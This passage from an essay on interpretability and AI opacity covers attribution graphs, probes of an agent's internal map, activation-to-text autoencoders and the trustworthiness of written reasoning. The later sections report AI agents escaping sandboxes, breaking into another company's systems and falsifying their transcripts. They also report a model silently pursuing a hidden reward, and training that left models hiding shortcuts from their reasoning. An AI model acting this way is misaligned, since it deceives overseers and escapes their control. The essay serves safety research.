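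They then estimated how much each feature active on a given prompt raises or lowers the activity of later features and the probability of the output. These effects are the connections in an attribution graph, which covers a single response. They removed the weak connections and manually grouped features with related meanings. Because the replacement model is imperfect, the graph also has "error nodes" for activity that no feature accounts for.

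In the couplet, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The sound of "grab it" had activated features for that rhyme, which had activated those for the two words. The "rabbit" features then helped produce the last word of the line and also the earlier word "like", which sets up the comparison.

This was only a hypothesis, because the graph describes the replacement model. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing the activity inside Claude itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model rewrote the line to lead up to "habit". If it had still written about rabbits, the account would have been wrong. They could also insert a word they chose. After a line about moonlight, the model had originally written about "the peaceful night", but with features for "green" inserted, it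 wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." Across 25 poems, it ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time. In the carrot couplet, the change worked only at the line break, where the plan appeared in the graph.

In the poem, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose an ending and worked towards it, even though the training loss scores one token at a time. This is good evidence against the view that a next-word predictor can only look one word ahead. It doesn't show that pretraining taught the model to plan, because the model had further training. Nothing outside the poem responded to what the model wrote, so it planned without the feedback that purposive competence requires.

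The method also misses a lot. The team found planned words in only about half the poems it examined, either because the model sometimes doesn't plan or because no feature captured the word. The graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. Even in those examples, the graphs explain only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The method uses the network's attention patterns, which determine how information moves from one token to another, without explaining them.

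### Looking for a goal inside an agent

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked inside an agent given a larger aim than finding a rhyme, which was to reach a goal on a grid. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a text drawing of the whole grid, including its walls and the goal. At each turn, the model wrote out some reasoning and then moved one square up, down, left or right. The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 squares, and from open floors to mazes.

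The share of the agent's moves that were the best available fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest, and from 100% on open floors to 67% in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the agent wasn't just favouring certain directions. It also fetched a key every time it needed one to open a door. But when the researchers removed the door, so that the key was useless, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suspect it had learned from its training data that keys mean progress in games. If so, what people have written about games sometimes led it away from the goal in the prompt.

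An agent that goes wrong in a maze may be failing to pursue the goal, or it may have a mistaken idea of where things are. To tell these apart, the team trained probes to read the grid from the model's internal activity just before it began to reason. Given that activity and the coordinates of a square, each probe predicted what was there. On 11×11 grids, a simple linear probe got 39% of the squares right and a small neural network got 76%. The better probe placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, even on the largest grids, but it was poor at finding walls.

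Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best move on the decoded map, as if it were the true grid. Of the moves that were mistakes on the true grid, 58% were correct on the decoded one. They conclude that many of the agent's failures came from an inaccurate picture of its surroundings rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

That is plausible, but the figure overstates the evidence for it. On an open floor, two of the four possible moves often bring the agent closer to the goal, so even a badly wrong map would make some mistakes look correct by chance. The agent's moves also fitted the true grid slightly better than the decoded one (87% against 82.5%, averaged over grid sizes). Either the model contains information about the grid that the probe can't decode, or it gets that information from somewhere the probe wasn't applied.

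The team had less success reading the agent's plans. A separate decoder tried to predict the agent's next ten moves at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time from activity before the written reasoning and 66.5% of the time from activity after it. Its best result for the first five moves together was 7.3%, compared with 0.1% for random guessing, though that baseline is easy to beat because real routes often go several squares in the same direction. Reasoning seemed to shift the model's focus from the map to the next step. The probe's accuracy on the map fell from 75% to 60% after reasoning, and plans of five moves or more also became harder to read.

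The largest gap in the evidence concerns what causes the model's moves. In preliminary tests, the researchers replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different place. This affected the model's choice of move only when they did it in every layer at once, and only at certain tokens. Changing one layer, at tokens like those the probes had read, did not affect the move. As with the Othello board, one can read the map from the model's activity, but this doesn't show that the model uses it to choose moves. The "goal" that the probe located is a square labelled as the goal in the prompt, and a model could represent that square's location without trying to reach it.

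### Turning activity into text

The rhyme and grid studies both took a great deal of work to explain small tasks. A newer approach uses a language model to write the explanations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of the model under study. One receives a snapshot of the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, and writes a short text about it. The other receives only the text and is trained to reconstruct the numbers. The closer the reconstruction, the higher the reward for the copy that wrote the text. On a scale where 0 means predicting the average snapshot every time and 1 means a perfect reconstruction, the trained pairs score 0.6 to 0.8.

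The team repeated the carrot experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model. The text for the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese, then used the second copy to convert the edit into a change in the model's activity. The couplet then ended in "mouse" or "house", but only about half the time.

The method has helped locate at least one fault. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. The method's texts suggested that the model was already treating the user as a native Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with answers mistakenly left in the original language.

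It can also provide evidence about a model's aims. In one test, a user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the texts did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the texts and fed the difference back into the model, it chose odd numbers much more often. The edit didn't specify which number to write, so the reward was probably one of the model's reasons for choosing even numbers.

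However, training rewards only accurate reconstruction, and the texts contain many false statements. Some refer to lines that don't appear in what the model has read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes are more reliable than details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at neighbouring tokens. They could check this against the original passage. Nobody has an independent record of a model's beliefs, so claims about its beliefs are much harder to check.

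In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey explains that Anthropic's team now puts less effort into fully understanding a network's mechanisms and more into safety work that could produce results within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of those mechanisms has proved difficult, while turning internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses such tools in monitoring, but the team doesn't think they are reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier (Nanda et al.).

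Researchers at the company Goodfire think it is too soon to conclude that language models are opaque. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field was misled by an early image-recognition network in which almost no neuron in the last layer made sense. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of those neurons were easy to interpret. His working hypothesis is that researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that the functions of neurons in language models can be described briefly and predicted. The blogger testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, finds the work convincing but points out that outsiders can't tell whether it applies to the leading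 labs' unpublished designs. Knowing what each neuron does would be a big advance, but most of the work of explaining a long piece of reasoning would remain.

### How far to trust written reasoning

Reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers takes much less work than examining its internal activity, and can be very useful. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The system wasn't running at the time. Investigators later worked from about 1,300 transcripts, and none of the published reports mentions examining the model's internal activity. But the agents had researched how to edit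 their own transcripts, and METR found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

Training can also make a model's written reasoning a less reliable record of what the model does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to cheating became 61% less frequent over the run, but signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before.

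If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to the signs of cheating, every 100 at the start had become 126 by the end. The number that appeared in the model's reasoning would have fallen from 89 to 80, while the number left out would have risen from 11 to 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen a slight improvement.

Google avoids this by not penalising what its models write in their reasoning. That doesn't help if a model no longer needs to write its reasoning down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Written reasoning is most trustworthy when the model can't do the task without it and training hasn't taught the model to leave things out. As models improve, they will need written reasoning for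 fewer tasks.

### Building it and recognising it

Opacity hasn't stopped developers from making models more capable. They choose an objective, train a model, test it and keep what works, none of which requires knowing how the model produces its results. Evolution produced human intelligence without any understanding of how it works. Voss's complaint is therefore a poor reason to think that language models can't become generally intelligent, although it may be a good reason not to rely on them where mistakes could be dangerous, such as in running a hospital.

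Opacity could still slow developers down. They found the badly translated training examples because they could look inside the model. If Sutskever is right that current models lack something important, it would help to know what they have learned instead of guessing from their mistakes. These are reasons to expect wasted effort, but they don't show that there is a limit on what training can produce.

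General intelligence is harder to recognise when we can't see how a model works inside. Roitblat argued that a correct answer doesn't reveal how a system reached it, as the addition example shows. Testing models on new kinds of problem can partly make up for this, because memorised answers and borrowed descriptions will eventually fail. Such tests are less help in deciding whether to trust a model, because the most worrying failures would occur only when the model detected no signs of a test.

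Even if we could label every neuron in a language model, that wouldn't fully settle whether it has goals of its own, because Birhane and McGann's objection about stakes would still stand. Failing to find a goal inside a model also isn't evidence that it has none, because current tools miss so much of its activity.

### Auditing models with known goals

To test how much opacity prevents them from learning about a model, researchers need models whose goals they already know. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one that other researchers had deliberately misaligned. AI agents looking for the cause of the misalignment did better when they could read the model's internal activity as text, and they could find the cause without seeing the training data responsible.

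A larger version would use dozens of models trained to behave identically on a large set of tests. Some would have different hidden goals, and some would have none. One group of auditors would see only the models' behaviour, including their written reasoning, while another would also see their internal activity. Each group would predict what every model would do in new situations where the goals call for different actions. If both groups did equally well, behaviour alone would be enough evidence, at least for goals like these. Goals that researchers plant may be easier to find than goals that arise on their own, so the auditors' success would need to be repeated on faults that developers had found by accident and already traced.

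The same design would work for descriptions and skills. Researchers could invent a procedure, train some models on written accounts of it and others through practice, and stop training when their scores matched. Auditors would then have to predict which models would still perform well when the conditions changed.

Comparing two engineering teams could test whether opacity slows the development of language models. Both teams would receive the same faulty model, but only one would be allowed to look inside it. If that team made repairs faster, and its repairs held up better in situations neither team had tested, opacity would be slowing developers' progress as well as reducing trust.
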